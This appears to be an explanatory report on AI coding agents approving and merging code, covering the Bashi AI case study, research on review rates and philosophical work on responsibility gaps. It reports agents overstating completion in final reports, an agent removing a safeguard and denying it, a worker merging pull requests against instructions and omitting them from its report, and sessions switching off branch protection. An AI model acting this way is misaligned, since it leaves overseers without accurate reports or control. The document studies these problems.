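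Agents' reporting errors tend to overstate what they completed. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents. All nine of the unsupported final reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A manager can therefore give more weight to an agent's admission than to its claim of success. Agents are also often open about breaking a rule as they break it. In Okamoto's experiments, 96% of the answers that broke the purchasing rule mentioned it. There are exceptions. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safeguard and then denied it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

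### The person who gives the instructions

The engineer still has a manager, a reputation and a conscience. These might restrain the agent through her, but delegation can weaken them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people for the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, over ten rolls. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others chose how a simple machine would report them. Two runs of the experiment, with 597 and 801 people, produced nearly the same results.

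| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who acted honestly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each result | 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | State what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Choose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A machine that pursued a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

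People avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. That is hard to avoid when they write the rule "if the die shows one, report six", but easier when they turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine. The figure for the dial needs some care because only one of its seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. A participant choosing at random would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

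A further experiment used written instructions, which is how people direct agents now. About a quarter of participants asked for some cheating, and they asked it of humans about as often as of language models. Across this experiment and a similar one about declaring income for tax, people fully obeyed instructions to cheat only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 60% to 95% of the time. Adding an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating to the end of the participant's instruction reduced the models' obedience most. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all several generations old, and current models may refuse more often. The results for the people who gave the instructions don't depend on the age of the models.

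Nobody in these experiments reviewed software, and an engineer who skips a review is seldom trying to cheat anyone. But her instructions to an agent can be vague in the same way. If she tells it to keep the payment system running and gives it administrator rights, she never has to write "merge without review", and may never ask herself whether she would. An explicit instruction about review would make her decide in advance. Using an agent also removes a possible objection, since a colleague might have refused to bypass review.

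### No promotion to lose, and a transcript

Some of the pressures on the engineer make her work worse, and an agent doesn't need those. It has no mortgage or annual staff review. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models would respond to career incentives anyway. Models including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 played a senior associate at an audit firm who had to estimate a figure in a client's accounts, such as the allowance for customers who will not pay. Someone then disagreed with the estimate without giving any evidence. In some versions, the partner in charge added that the associate was the front runner for promotion, or the client's finance chief hinted at a job.

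A hint of promotion made the models less likely to give way, and their responses identified the hint as a threat to their independence. The traditional view is that such hints make human auditors more likely to give way. Plain disagreement had more effect on the models. The partner's unsupported objection shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve model configurations that Wang tested, and objections from a colleague of equal rank or from a reviewer at another firm did so in seven. An agent that reviews code might likewise ignore an inducement but withdraw a sound objection because the author repeats that the code is fine. Wang's models only role-played in text and had no tools, and a promotion hint in the middle of an audit is a rather obvious test of ethics.

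Agents don't tire either. Their weights don't change over the day, and a fresh session can review the fortieth change of the day as closely as the first. But the wording of a request can put an agent under time pressure. When an employee in Okamoto's experiments mentioned an urgent deadline, and the rule was softly worded and carried a small fine, none of the twelve models complied with the rule more than 9% of the time. Adding a strict instruction to obey the law regardless of what a user asked fully restored compliance in only one model.

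The strongest argument for agents is that the program running one can save a complete list of the files it opened and the commands it ran, in order, with the output of each, which no engineer leaves behind. Smyth's team used this kind of record to count the unread files. Checking can also be partly automated. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in an agent's report with the record of the session. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same underlying model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which might discourage some of the dishonesty they found.

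The shop's manager could learn more from the transcript about what happened at two in the morning on the second night than she could have learned about the first night from the engineer's memory. But someone would have to have saved the transcript, and she would need a way to find it from a merge recorded only under the engineer's name.

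## Can the records show whether a person or an agent decided?

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) matched saved transcripts to merges for twelve weeks of software changes at his own company, a London startup called Bashi AI. For nearly all the recent approvals and merges made through his account, he could tell that an agent had submitted them, but not whether he or the agent had decided that a change should go in.

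### Three people and many sessions

Bashi AI builds software that helps credit funds decide whether to lend to a company. The software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents, and prospective clients asked how the startup protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls. Under one criterion, CC8.1, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. Manji chose to offer a second reviewer as his evidence, though the criterion does not require one. Every change to the main branch and every release to customers would need a passing test run and approval from an account other than the author's.

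Manji was the technical lead. Two software engineers reviewed changes and wrote code, using agents themselves. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once in different roles. An orchestrator session tracked the work, wrote instructions for other sessions and ran the merges. A project-management session reviewed pull requests, drafted messages for Manji and submitted approvals. "Lane" sessions each built one feature or handled one data task. Any session could start "workers" for single steps.

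These sessions had no GitHub accounts of their own and used Manji's, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection settings. When an engineer opened a pull request, the project-management session reviewed it, checked that the tests had passed and approved it as Manji. GitHub counted the approval because it came from an account other than the author's. Manji had designed the process to work this way, so nobody was evading the rule.

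### The test for each merge

Manji did not rely on GitHub having enforced the rule. He went back to its records and tested every merge against two conditions, both of which concern the pull request's final commit, the exact version that went in:

- An account other than the author's approved that commit before the merge. The approval had to be that reviewer's latest review, and it did not count if GitHub or a person had since dismissed it.
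- The required tests succeeded on that commit, and the run both started and finished before the merge. If there were several runs, the last one to start before the merge counted.

The timing matters because a test that passes after a merge cannot have been a reason for merging.

Manji works through a typical pull request, which came from an engineer's account and changed 922 lines. All four of its original commits carried a line crediting an agent, and the tests passed. A merge script then updated the branch from the main one, which added a commit and created a new final version. The other engineer's account approved that version, the tests passed on it, and Manji's account merged it 0.7 minutes later. Both conditions hold. GitHub's records show the author's and approver's accounts, the version approved, the test result and the time of the merge. An auditor would find these records complete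 but could not tell from them whether anyone had read the 922 lines.

### 71 approvals submitted by sessions

The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Of these, 229 carried an explicit agent marker, such as a co-author line. Another 428 came from Manji's account without a marker, and he attributes them to agents because his agent sessions opened nearly all of his pull requests. He could check 342 of these against transcripts, and a session had opened 330 of them. In total, 657 pull requests, or 84%, are linked to agents. An automated service that updates outside components opened 63 more. The remaining 66 came from the engineers' accounts without a marker, but some of these may also be agents' work because the engineers used markers inconsistently.

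Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. The surviving ones went back to 14 September, and the team began following the review rule on 28 September. Manji searched the transcripts for commands that approve or merge a pull request and matched each command to the GitHub event that followed. He checked 30 of the matches by hand and found one error. From 28 September, his account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and a Claude Code session submitted every one of those approvals. His account also made 317 of the 332 merges that did not come from the update service. Sessions issued the command or ran the merge script for 262 of those 317, and set another 24 to merge automatically.

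From 3 October the rule applied without exceptions. Over the next two weeks the team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch, again excluding the update service, and all 263 met both conditions. An engineer's account had approved 192 of them. For the other 71, or 27%, a session had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71 cases, the engineer's change also carried an agent marker, which meant that one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval. GitHub's records showed these cases as one colleague approving another's work. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached customers.

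### Who acted and who decided

Manji describes the 71 as "approvals whose decider cannot be established", and argues that the evidence does not support reading them as changes that no person had approved. He made some of the decisions himself and had a session submit them. He left others to a session that he had told to review the change adversarially. He kept no note of which were which, and both kinds of approval look the same on GitHub.

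The transcripts don't settle the matter either. They contain the session's review and the command it issued, but they don't show whether Manji had read the change. For a pull request that his account both approved and merged, the evidence comes to this:

| Step | What the evidence shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the change | Agent markers, and the command that opened the pull request | How much of it an agent wrote |
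| Reviewing it | The session's own review | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or a session decided |
| Submitting the approval | The account, from GitHub, and the session, from the transcript | Nothing |
| Merging | The account, and the session or script that used it | Whose instruction it followed |

An auditor asking about one of the 71 has a name to start from, and Manji can explain the arrangement because he set up the agents. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires an actor to explain his own conduct, and for any particular change, Manji may not know whether he made the decision.

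The 192 approvals from the engineers' accounts do not prove that a person made each decision. Manji had transcripts only from his own machine, so he could not check whether agents had submitted any of the approvals and had to ask the engineers.

### What the engineers said

Both engineers answered five questions privately. They rated from one to five whether they had read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests, and one gave a three and the other a four. The engineer who gave a three explained that review agents read the change, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided whether to block the change and exactly what to post. A person made the decision, but it depended on what the agents noticed. Manji points out that a person who checks an agent's findings may share its blind spots.

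The same engineer gave a two for knowing whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request. One clue was a "(via Claude)" tag on some pull requests. The engineer also said that knowing made no difference, because agents reviewed agent-built work either way, and the findings were then checked against real data.

Both engineers thought their reviews had mattered when they checked a change against something outside it, such as real financial data or extreme values. One had found a test that passed on the company's servers but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. On 16 October the same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone first fix a figure that could wrongly pass as valid. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary ones, which misstated a decision that a person had clearly made. Manji's account merged both changes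 without the fix.

### Merges that the rule did not cover

Agents also acted where the rule did not apply. On 14 October they had built a redesign of the product's screens as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. Only the lowest was due to merge directly into the main branch. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, each with a written review. The orchestrator then issued a single command that merged the upper seven downwards, one into the next, in 58 seconds.

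Every merge added a commit to the pull request below it. When the command reached each of the next six pull requests, the existing approval was for an outdated version, and the tests on the new version had not started. Those tests began eight to eleven minutes after the merges, and all of them passed. The merges did not break the company's rule, which covered only the main branch and releases. Before the combined change of 1,325 lines was merged into the main branch, GitHub cancelled the old approval, the engineer approved the new version, and the tests ran. Anyone reading the history would still conclude that Manji had made seven merges in under a minute.

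Before 3 October, the rule was sometimes off. In the first ten weeks, while the team was still setting up its process, 103 of 391 merges met both conditions. In the five days before full enforcement, 41 of 59 did. Most of the 18 exceptions happened during a security emergency that the team had logged, when scripts run by agents suspended the protection for one merge at a time. The team later approved 14 of the 18 but never approved the other four. Agent sessions made every change to the protection settings that appears in the transcripts. They could do this because the account they used to approve changes could also switch off the approval requirement.

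Written instructions did little to restrain the sessions. In August, a worker told to research a question and take no action merged two pull requests. Its report did not mention the merges, and Manji found them through a routine query. He and his agents wrote corrections into files for later sessions to read. Of 45 corrections from late September and early October, three were backed by a technical mechanism and seven were partly backed by one. The other 35 were only text, which a session would see only if it received the file.

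Manji's study covers one company with three people in engineering, and full enforcement lasted two weeks. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to report and manages the two people he surveyed. Claude helped him analyse the data and write the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence. But the central finding is awkward for a company about to show an auditor its controls, which is some reason to trust the finding. Three days after the study ended, his agents were still using his account, though he planned to give them their own identities before the audit.

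### How common is this?

No one has counted the approvals that agents submit as people. The nearest evidence from inside companies is a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). In the survey, 68% said their organisation could not clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. Agents worked under human users' identities at 31% of the organisations and under shared service accounts at 43%. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, which covered agents of every sort. The results suggest that Bashi AI's arrangement is fairly ordinary, but they don't show how many companies let agents approve anything.

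Research on public code offers much larger samples. Most of it draws on AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) used it to reconstruct the history of 29,585 pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, and classified each by who made the first commit and who merged it. For Cursor, Devin and Copilot, an agent started at least 96% of the pull requests. Across all five tools, automated accounts made only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total.

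Chung and Hassan examined these 54. In 33 cases a person had reviewed the change before the automated account merged it, so they regard the decision as human and the automation as only carrying it out. The other 21 had no recorded review. A person could have set them to merge once the tests passed, someone could have waived the review requirement, or an agent could have decided alone. GitHub's public records look the same in each case. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the project's branch protection settings, which only administrators can see.

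They also distinguish endorsement, meaning that someone clearly accepted a particular pull request, from accountability for the code once it is merged. A team can be accountable for code that nobody visibly endorsed. The data also don't show whether a review was thorough or just a 30-second "LGTM".

The 21 merges can only set an upper limit on how often agents merged under automated accounts. Chung and Hassan treat them as an upper limit on how often agents had real authority to merge, but their method counts a merge that an agent makes through a developer's ordinary account as human. They classed an account as an agent's if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude", and they classed every other account as human. The hundreds of merges that sessions made through Manji's account would probably all have counted as his.

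### How many get a human review?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, checked who reviewed 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. They found no recorded review on 61.4% and reviews only by other agents on 22.7%. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

The low figure seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's own pull requests. Such a command shows that someone was present, but it isn't a judgement on the code.

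These percentages could be wrong in either direction. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although somebody may have read it or approved it silently. They also treated a review from a person's account as human unless the account behaved like a bot, so they could have missed an agent that posted as its user. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a smaller and more recent count, could have missed such agents too. It reports that 44.3% of 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer, and it counts any account as human if it is neither the author's nor a bot. All 71 of the disputed merges at Bashi AI would have counted as human-reviewed under that definition.

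How quickly a pull request is merged is another clue to whether a person decided. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Agents' pull requests were about three times as likely as people's to be merged within two minutes without any review or comment. Two minutes is too short for a careful review of a large change, but a developer who works with an agent on her own computer may have read everything and made her decision before she opened the pull request, which is where the public record begins.

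Even when somebody clearly made the decision, the record often lacks a reason. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests and found no explanation for 33% of them in the comments, the test results or the circumstances of the closure. Of 364 merged pull requests, 79% showed neither a round of feedback nor a correction by the reviewer.

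### Why public counts miss agents

Agents are easier to identify in public data when they use their own accounts, as Copilot and Devin do. Russo explains that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who started them. This casts doubt on another of Chung and Hassan's findings, that people initiated over 95% of the pull requests from OpenAI's tools and Claude Code, because some of those people may only have given the agent its task. The use of developers' accounts also makes it harder to compare agents with people. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that many agent pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project, so his study compares agent-written pull requests with others, rather than agents with people working alone.

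An agent that uses a developer's account may still sign its commits, but signing is optional. Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets users turn its signature off. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default setting for crediting Copilot in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed in three consecutive releases. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who wrote long instructions telling Claude Code not to sign, and others who automated the removal of labels that Codex adds. Signatures can also disappear by accident when a platform combines a pull request's commits into one.

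Some developers commit an agent's work by hand because they want to check it first. A missing agent signature can therefore mean that a person took more care than usual, that someone wanted to hide the agent, or that the signature was off by default.

A search that relies on one kind of trace can miss most of an agent's work. Khosravani and Mockus combined several kinds and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in public projects. Searching only for Claude Code's own account found 3.3% of them, and a census based on pull requests would have missed 79% of the projects that contained them. Robbes and colleagues looked at 500 projects where visible agent commits had fallen to zero. In half of them, someone had since added or edited instruction files for agents, which suggests that developers there were still using agents. They also expect companies to use agents more than open-source projects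 do, because employers can pay for them. Most company code is private, so studies of public projects don't cover it.

Software can't reliably make up for missing records by recognising an agent's style. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits, removed the signatures and trained programs to tell which ones agents had written. Agents accounted for about 6% of the commits in the test, and only a third of the commits that the best program flagged were known to be an agent's. Its real accuracy may be somewhat better, because some of the supposedly human commits could be unsigned agent work. Most of the useful clues came from the size of the change and the length of the message. Claude Code's typical commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for a person's.

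An approval gives such a program much less to work with, because it consists of an account, a version, a status and a time, often with no text. Where there is text, its style may indicate whether a person or an agent wrote it, but not which of them made the decision. The engineer at Bashi AI checked the findings in reviews that agents had drafted, decided what to do about the change, and then posted the reviews. A perfect detector would label those reviews as machine-written, even though the engineer made the decision.

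## Can the person who approved an agent's work fairly be held responsible?

Suppose that after the second double charge, the online shop requires a person to approve whatever the agent writes. A month later, the engineer spends five minutes on a 900-line change from the agent and approves it, and customers are charged twice again. This time her name is on the approval, and she made the decision herself. But she didn't write the code and may not have understood it, so it isn't obvious that her manager can fairly blame her for what the code did.

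### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were discussing this problem long before agents wrote software. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has three steps:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and was free to act differently.
2. When a machine learns as it operates, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
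3. It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm it causes.

The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what to expect, and she accepts responsibility for the results by switching the machine on. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. Matthias contrasts this with a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since it was installed, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay.

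The lift acts on its decision at once, whereas an agent's pull request takes effect only if someone accepts it. The engineer doesn't have to predict what the agent will write. She can read the finished code, run it, ask about it or refuse it. She therefore controls whether the change goes in, and what she can foresee depends largely on how much time and skill she can give to reviewing it.

Matthias called human checking a trivial solution. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he wrote, nobody would need the program. The same reasoning applies to a company that uses agents because they write more code than its staff can. It has experts, but not enough of them to study every change. Matthias also recognised that supervision can be impossible for purely economic reasons, so the responsibility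 gap he described can arise when an approver doesn't have enough time to check the work.

### Replies to Matthias

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts replies to the responsibility gap into three groups. Some writers doubt that the gap exists, others accept that it does but see little reason for concern, and others consider it a real problem. Some philosophers think people can solve it.

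Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. Some of the ways people hold each other responsible also work on an agent. The shop's manager can attribute the faulty code to it, ask it for an explanation and withdraw its access. These steps may prevent another failure, but they don't settle whether the engineer deserves blame for this one.

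Königs accepts that gaps can occur but thinks they need not worry us much. Matthias himself describes a harmless case, in which a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. A shop can treat many software failures the same way, by refunding the customers and adding a test without blaming anyone. This is less attractive when the harm is serious and the victims want an explanation. The engineer may also read code less carefully if she doesn't expect to answer for it.

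Another reply is that whoever chose to deploy the agent is responsible for the risk, because they knew that agents make mistakes, even if they couldn't predict a particular fault. Matthias would object that a statistic doesn't settle responsibility for a single event. People can know that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, he writes, and still not know whom to hold responsible when one fails. The objection has some force for a merged change, because the person who deployed the agent usually can't explain why these 900 lines seemed safe. But she can explain why the agent was working on the payment system, what access it had and how many people she assigned to check its work. She made those decisions with full control and good information, so the responsibility gap doesn't cover them.

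People might also close the responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, asks whether someone can become responsible for harm caused by AI by declaring that she is, much as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. He rejects the idea that a military commander can accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. But he thinks that people can make themselves answerable even after the harm has happened, by taking on a duty to explain and justify.

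An approval could be such a declaration if the team understood it as the engineer's promise to answer for the change, not just a record that she had no objection. But the promise wouldn't make her understand the change any better, and it would count for less if she had to approve everything to keep her job. When an agent session approves a change through her account without her knowledge, she has declared nothing, though she could still choose to answer for it later.

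### Answering without being at fault

Kiener later argued in *AI and Responsibility* that AI harm usually leaves many people responsible rather than none. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should punish the driver, but the child's parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer. He may only need to say that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. If he dismissed the accident as nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents and so wrong them again. Kiener distinguishes this duty to answer from strict liability in law, under which a person can face a penalty or have to pay compensation even after taking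 every precaution. Someone who is merely answerable can avoid blame by showing that she took proper care.

If the platform would have refused the merge without the engineer's approval, she meets both conditions, because her approval helped cause the double charge and a reviewer's job is to guard against faulty changes. The person who connected the agent to the payment system will often meet both conditions too. Kiener denies that these people divide a fixed amount of responsibility. If two reviewers approve a change that needed only one approval, each is fully answerable, because a colleague's mistake doesn't excuse their own. A third colleague who would have approved the change if the others had refused is not answerable, because he did not help cause the outcome.

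Shoemaker, whom Kiener discusses, takes a stricter view, on which people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. On this view the lorry driver isn't answerable, since he has no bad reason to defend and nothing to change about how he drives. A reviewer who had time to read the code and didn't is answerable on both views, because she has good grounds to decide differently next time, but the views disagree about a reviewer who read every line and missed a subtle fault. Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of cases like the driver's, but says the argument isn't conclusive.

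When many people are answerable, the customer who paid twice could ask the reviewer, the manager and the model's developer, and hear from each that they did their best. Kiener regards this as the real difficulty with AI and responsibility. Still, his distinction between answering and being at fault helps the shop's manager, who can fairly ask the engineer about the change before knowing whether she deserves blame. If she says she had five minutes to review 900 lines, the next person to question is whoever set that limit.

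### Blame for the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the reputation of the company behind it.

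One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light in the control room showed that the plant had sent a command to close a valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Public accounts of the accident stressed the operators' errors, although the control room's designers had given them a misleading light. Similarly, a green mark beside a pull request shows that the tests passed, but a reviewer may take it to mean that the change works.

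Experiments give Elish's idea some support. In 2020 Awad and colleagues asked people to allocate blame for a pedestrian's death in imagined accidents where a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. A faulty change that a reviewer fails to catch resembles the second situation, so observers may put less blame on the agent and the company that made it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the system had missed it too. Similarly, people might judge an approver more harshly for overruling an AI reviewer's warning.

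Neither experiment involved software, and the participants read about strangers, whereas the engineer's manager knows her and her workload. The experiments also show only whom people blame, not whether the blame is fair, which depends on what the approver could have done.

### More changes than anyone can check

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe how a company can put its reviewers in this position without anyone breaking a rule. They define two terms. Someone has authority over a decision if the organisation gives them the formal right to make it and recognises them as the one who made it, whether or not they understand it. Someone has capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what the change does and how it might fail, well enough to be responsible for it. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D when nobody has both:

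ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

In words, the decision took effect, and no entity E had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. This is narrower than Matthias's gap, because it concerns a decision that somebody formally made. E need not be a person. If the shop gave the right to merge to an AI reviewer that could work out what each change did, there would no longer be a vacuum under the formula, but the manager would still have nobody to question. Romanchuk and Bondar don't regard that arrangement as a solution for individual decisions either.

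Romanchuk and Bondar's main claim is that agents can produce decisions faster than people can properly check them. Let G be the number of decisions that need approval each day, and H the number that people can properly check. While G is no larger than H, reviewers can understand what they approve. A company can raise G by running more agents in parallel, but raising H takes more people or more of their time. Once G/H passes some threshold, which depends on the difficulty of the changes and the reviewers' expertise and tools, Romanchuk and Bondar expect approval to become a ritual in which reviewers rely on signals such as passing tests.

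Suppose three reviewers each have six hours a day for review, or 1,080 minutes in total, and agents produce 200 changes a day. The reviewers then have 5.4 minutes for each change. If they need 20 minutes to understand one, they can cover 54 a day, so agents produce changes (G) about 3.7 times as fast as reviewers can understand them (H). The other 146 changes must wait, or someone must approve them without understanding them. Understanding all 200 would take 12 reviewers.

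Six hours a day is a high estimate of the time someone spends reviewing code. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank, who typically spent about three hours a week on it. At 20 minutes per change, three people reviewing for that long could understand 27 changes a week. Bashi AI, the startup with three people in engineering, merged about 130 a week into its main branch in October 2026. Many of those changes may have needed much less than 20 minutes, but the comparison suggests that a company can produce more changes than its reviewers can understand even at fewer than 200 a day.

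Romanchuk and Bondar expect understanding to collapse once the time per change falls below the minimum, but this assumes that reviewers divide their time evenly. The three reviewers could instead spend 20 minutes on each of the 54 riskiest changes and approve the other 146 after a glance. That would leave a vacuum only for those 146, most of which might be harmless. By the paper's definition, there is also no vacuum if someone with the right to merge a change already understands it. A developer who worked through the code with an agent before opening the pull request may understand it well enough, however busy her colleagues are. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their claim to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. They include merges among these, but a team can often undo a merge within minutes, so deleting a customer's data is a clearer example.

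They see three solutions, each with a drawback. A company can slow its agents to a rate at which people can check their work, make someone responsible for whole batches of changes, or let the system decide and accept liability for the results as an organisation. A company might instead drift into keeping individual approvals at a rate that makes them meaningless, perhaps because this has no drawback at first.

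Whether it's fair to blame the engineer who had five minutes to review the change depends largely on whether she could have refused to approve it. If her manager set the pace and expected her to keep up, it's unfair to blame her for failing to understand the change, and the manager has more to explain than she does. But authority to approve normally includes authority to refuse. If she could have held the change back, or warned her manager that she was approving code unread, then approving it without doing either was her own decision.

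### Do more tests make matters worse?

A company with overloaded reviewers will probably add automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this widens the gap between approval and understanding. Checking for a green mark that shows the tests passed is quicker than reading code, so a reviewer with a fixed amount of time will check more marks and read less code. As the team gets used to this, its members also become less able to examine the code. After a failure, the reviewer points to the tests, which may rely on the agent's own report that it finished the work. One of their examples is a short program that accepts an agent's output as tested if it contains the words "tests: pass", even if no test ran.

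The paper presents no data for this. Its case study is schematic, and according to the paper, the result follows from its assumptions and needs no empirical validation. One assumption is that tests never leave reviewers with more time for understanding, which is doubtful. If good tests rule out enough possible faults to cut the time needed to understand a change from 20 minutes to 10, the three reviewers can cover 108 changes a day instead of 54. Tests can also reject bad changes before a person sees them. If they stopped 60 of the 200, the reviewers would have 140 left and nearly eight minutes for each. Each effect would narrow the gap in this example but not close it. Even if reviewers understood less, customers might be better off, because tests can catch faults that a careful reader would miss.

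The best available evidence on how reviewers use tests is a survey of 239 software practitioners in 31 countries (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*). Respondents answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. They were more likely to run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic in AI-written changes (65%) than in human-written ones (52%), but less likely to treat tests of the risky behaviour as sufficient for approval (24%, compared with 41%). More than half said they most often approved an AI-written change because they had reasoned through the critical cases themselves.

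*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, reports how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation once the automated checks had passed. For changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it did, 52% were likely to accept a person's version and 20% an AI's. That caution makes sense because automated tests may miss a small change in behaviour. Two-thirds of respondents also required the checks to pass before they would start reviewing an AI-written change. They were using tests to decide what to review, which is close to the opposite of what Romanchuk and Bondar fear.

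But these are people's descriptions of their own habits. Automation bias may still lead a tired reviewer with 40 changes left to rely on the passed automated checks. Settling this would take an experiment. Researchers could give reviewers the same changes and the same time, vary the number of automated checks, and then ask them to explain what they approved.

### What reviewers look for behind the code

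About 65% of the survey's respondents gave AI-written changes a lower initial trust rating than human-written ones, 24% rated both the same and 11% trusted the AI-written ones more. When judging a person's change, 78% considered the author's track record. When judging an AI's change, 58% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, but only 32% considered the reputation of the AI tool.

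They also became stricter when something remained uncertain, and more concerned about who owned the change, as Rahman and colleagues report:

| What respondents said they would do or want | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Block a change if they could not verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and make a note of the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Stop reviewing because ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
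| Want a statement that someone can explain and maintain the change | 16.3% | 33.9% |
| Want a named maintenance owner | 13.8% | 12.6% |

The last two rows suggest that reviewers want someone to have accepted responsibility for the particular change, not just a name attached to it. This is close to what Kiener means by making oneself answerable. One respondent explained, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". When an agent responds to an alarm and opens a pull request by itself, there may be no submitter in this sense. The reviewer is then the first person to see the change and has nobody to ask about it.

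Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41% said the AI lacked knowledge of the project, such as business rules or earlier design decisions. Around 30% mentioned code that looked right but wasn't, and a similar share mentioned the lack of an author who could explain or defend the change. Better agents may reduce the first two complaints, but the third depends on whether a person takes responsibility for the change.

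Reviewers also treat the work differently when they see little human effort in it. Rahman and colleagues analysed 128 answers about this, and 45% described reviewing such changes as more like an audit than a collaboration. Some complained that the submitter left the debugging to them. Respondents said they spent a smaller share of their review time writing feedback and a larger share running the code. If so, a team that reviews mostly agents' work may gradually lose some of the teaching that used to happen in reviews.

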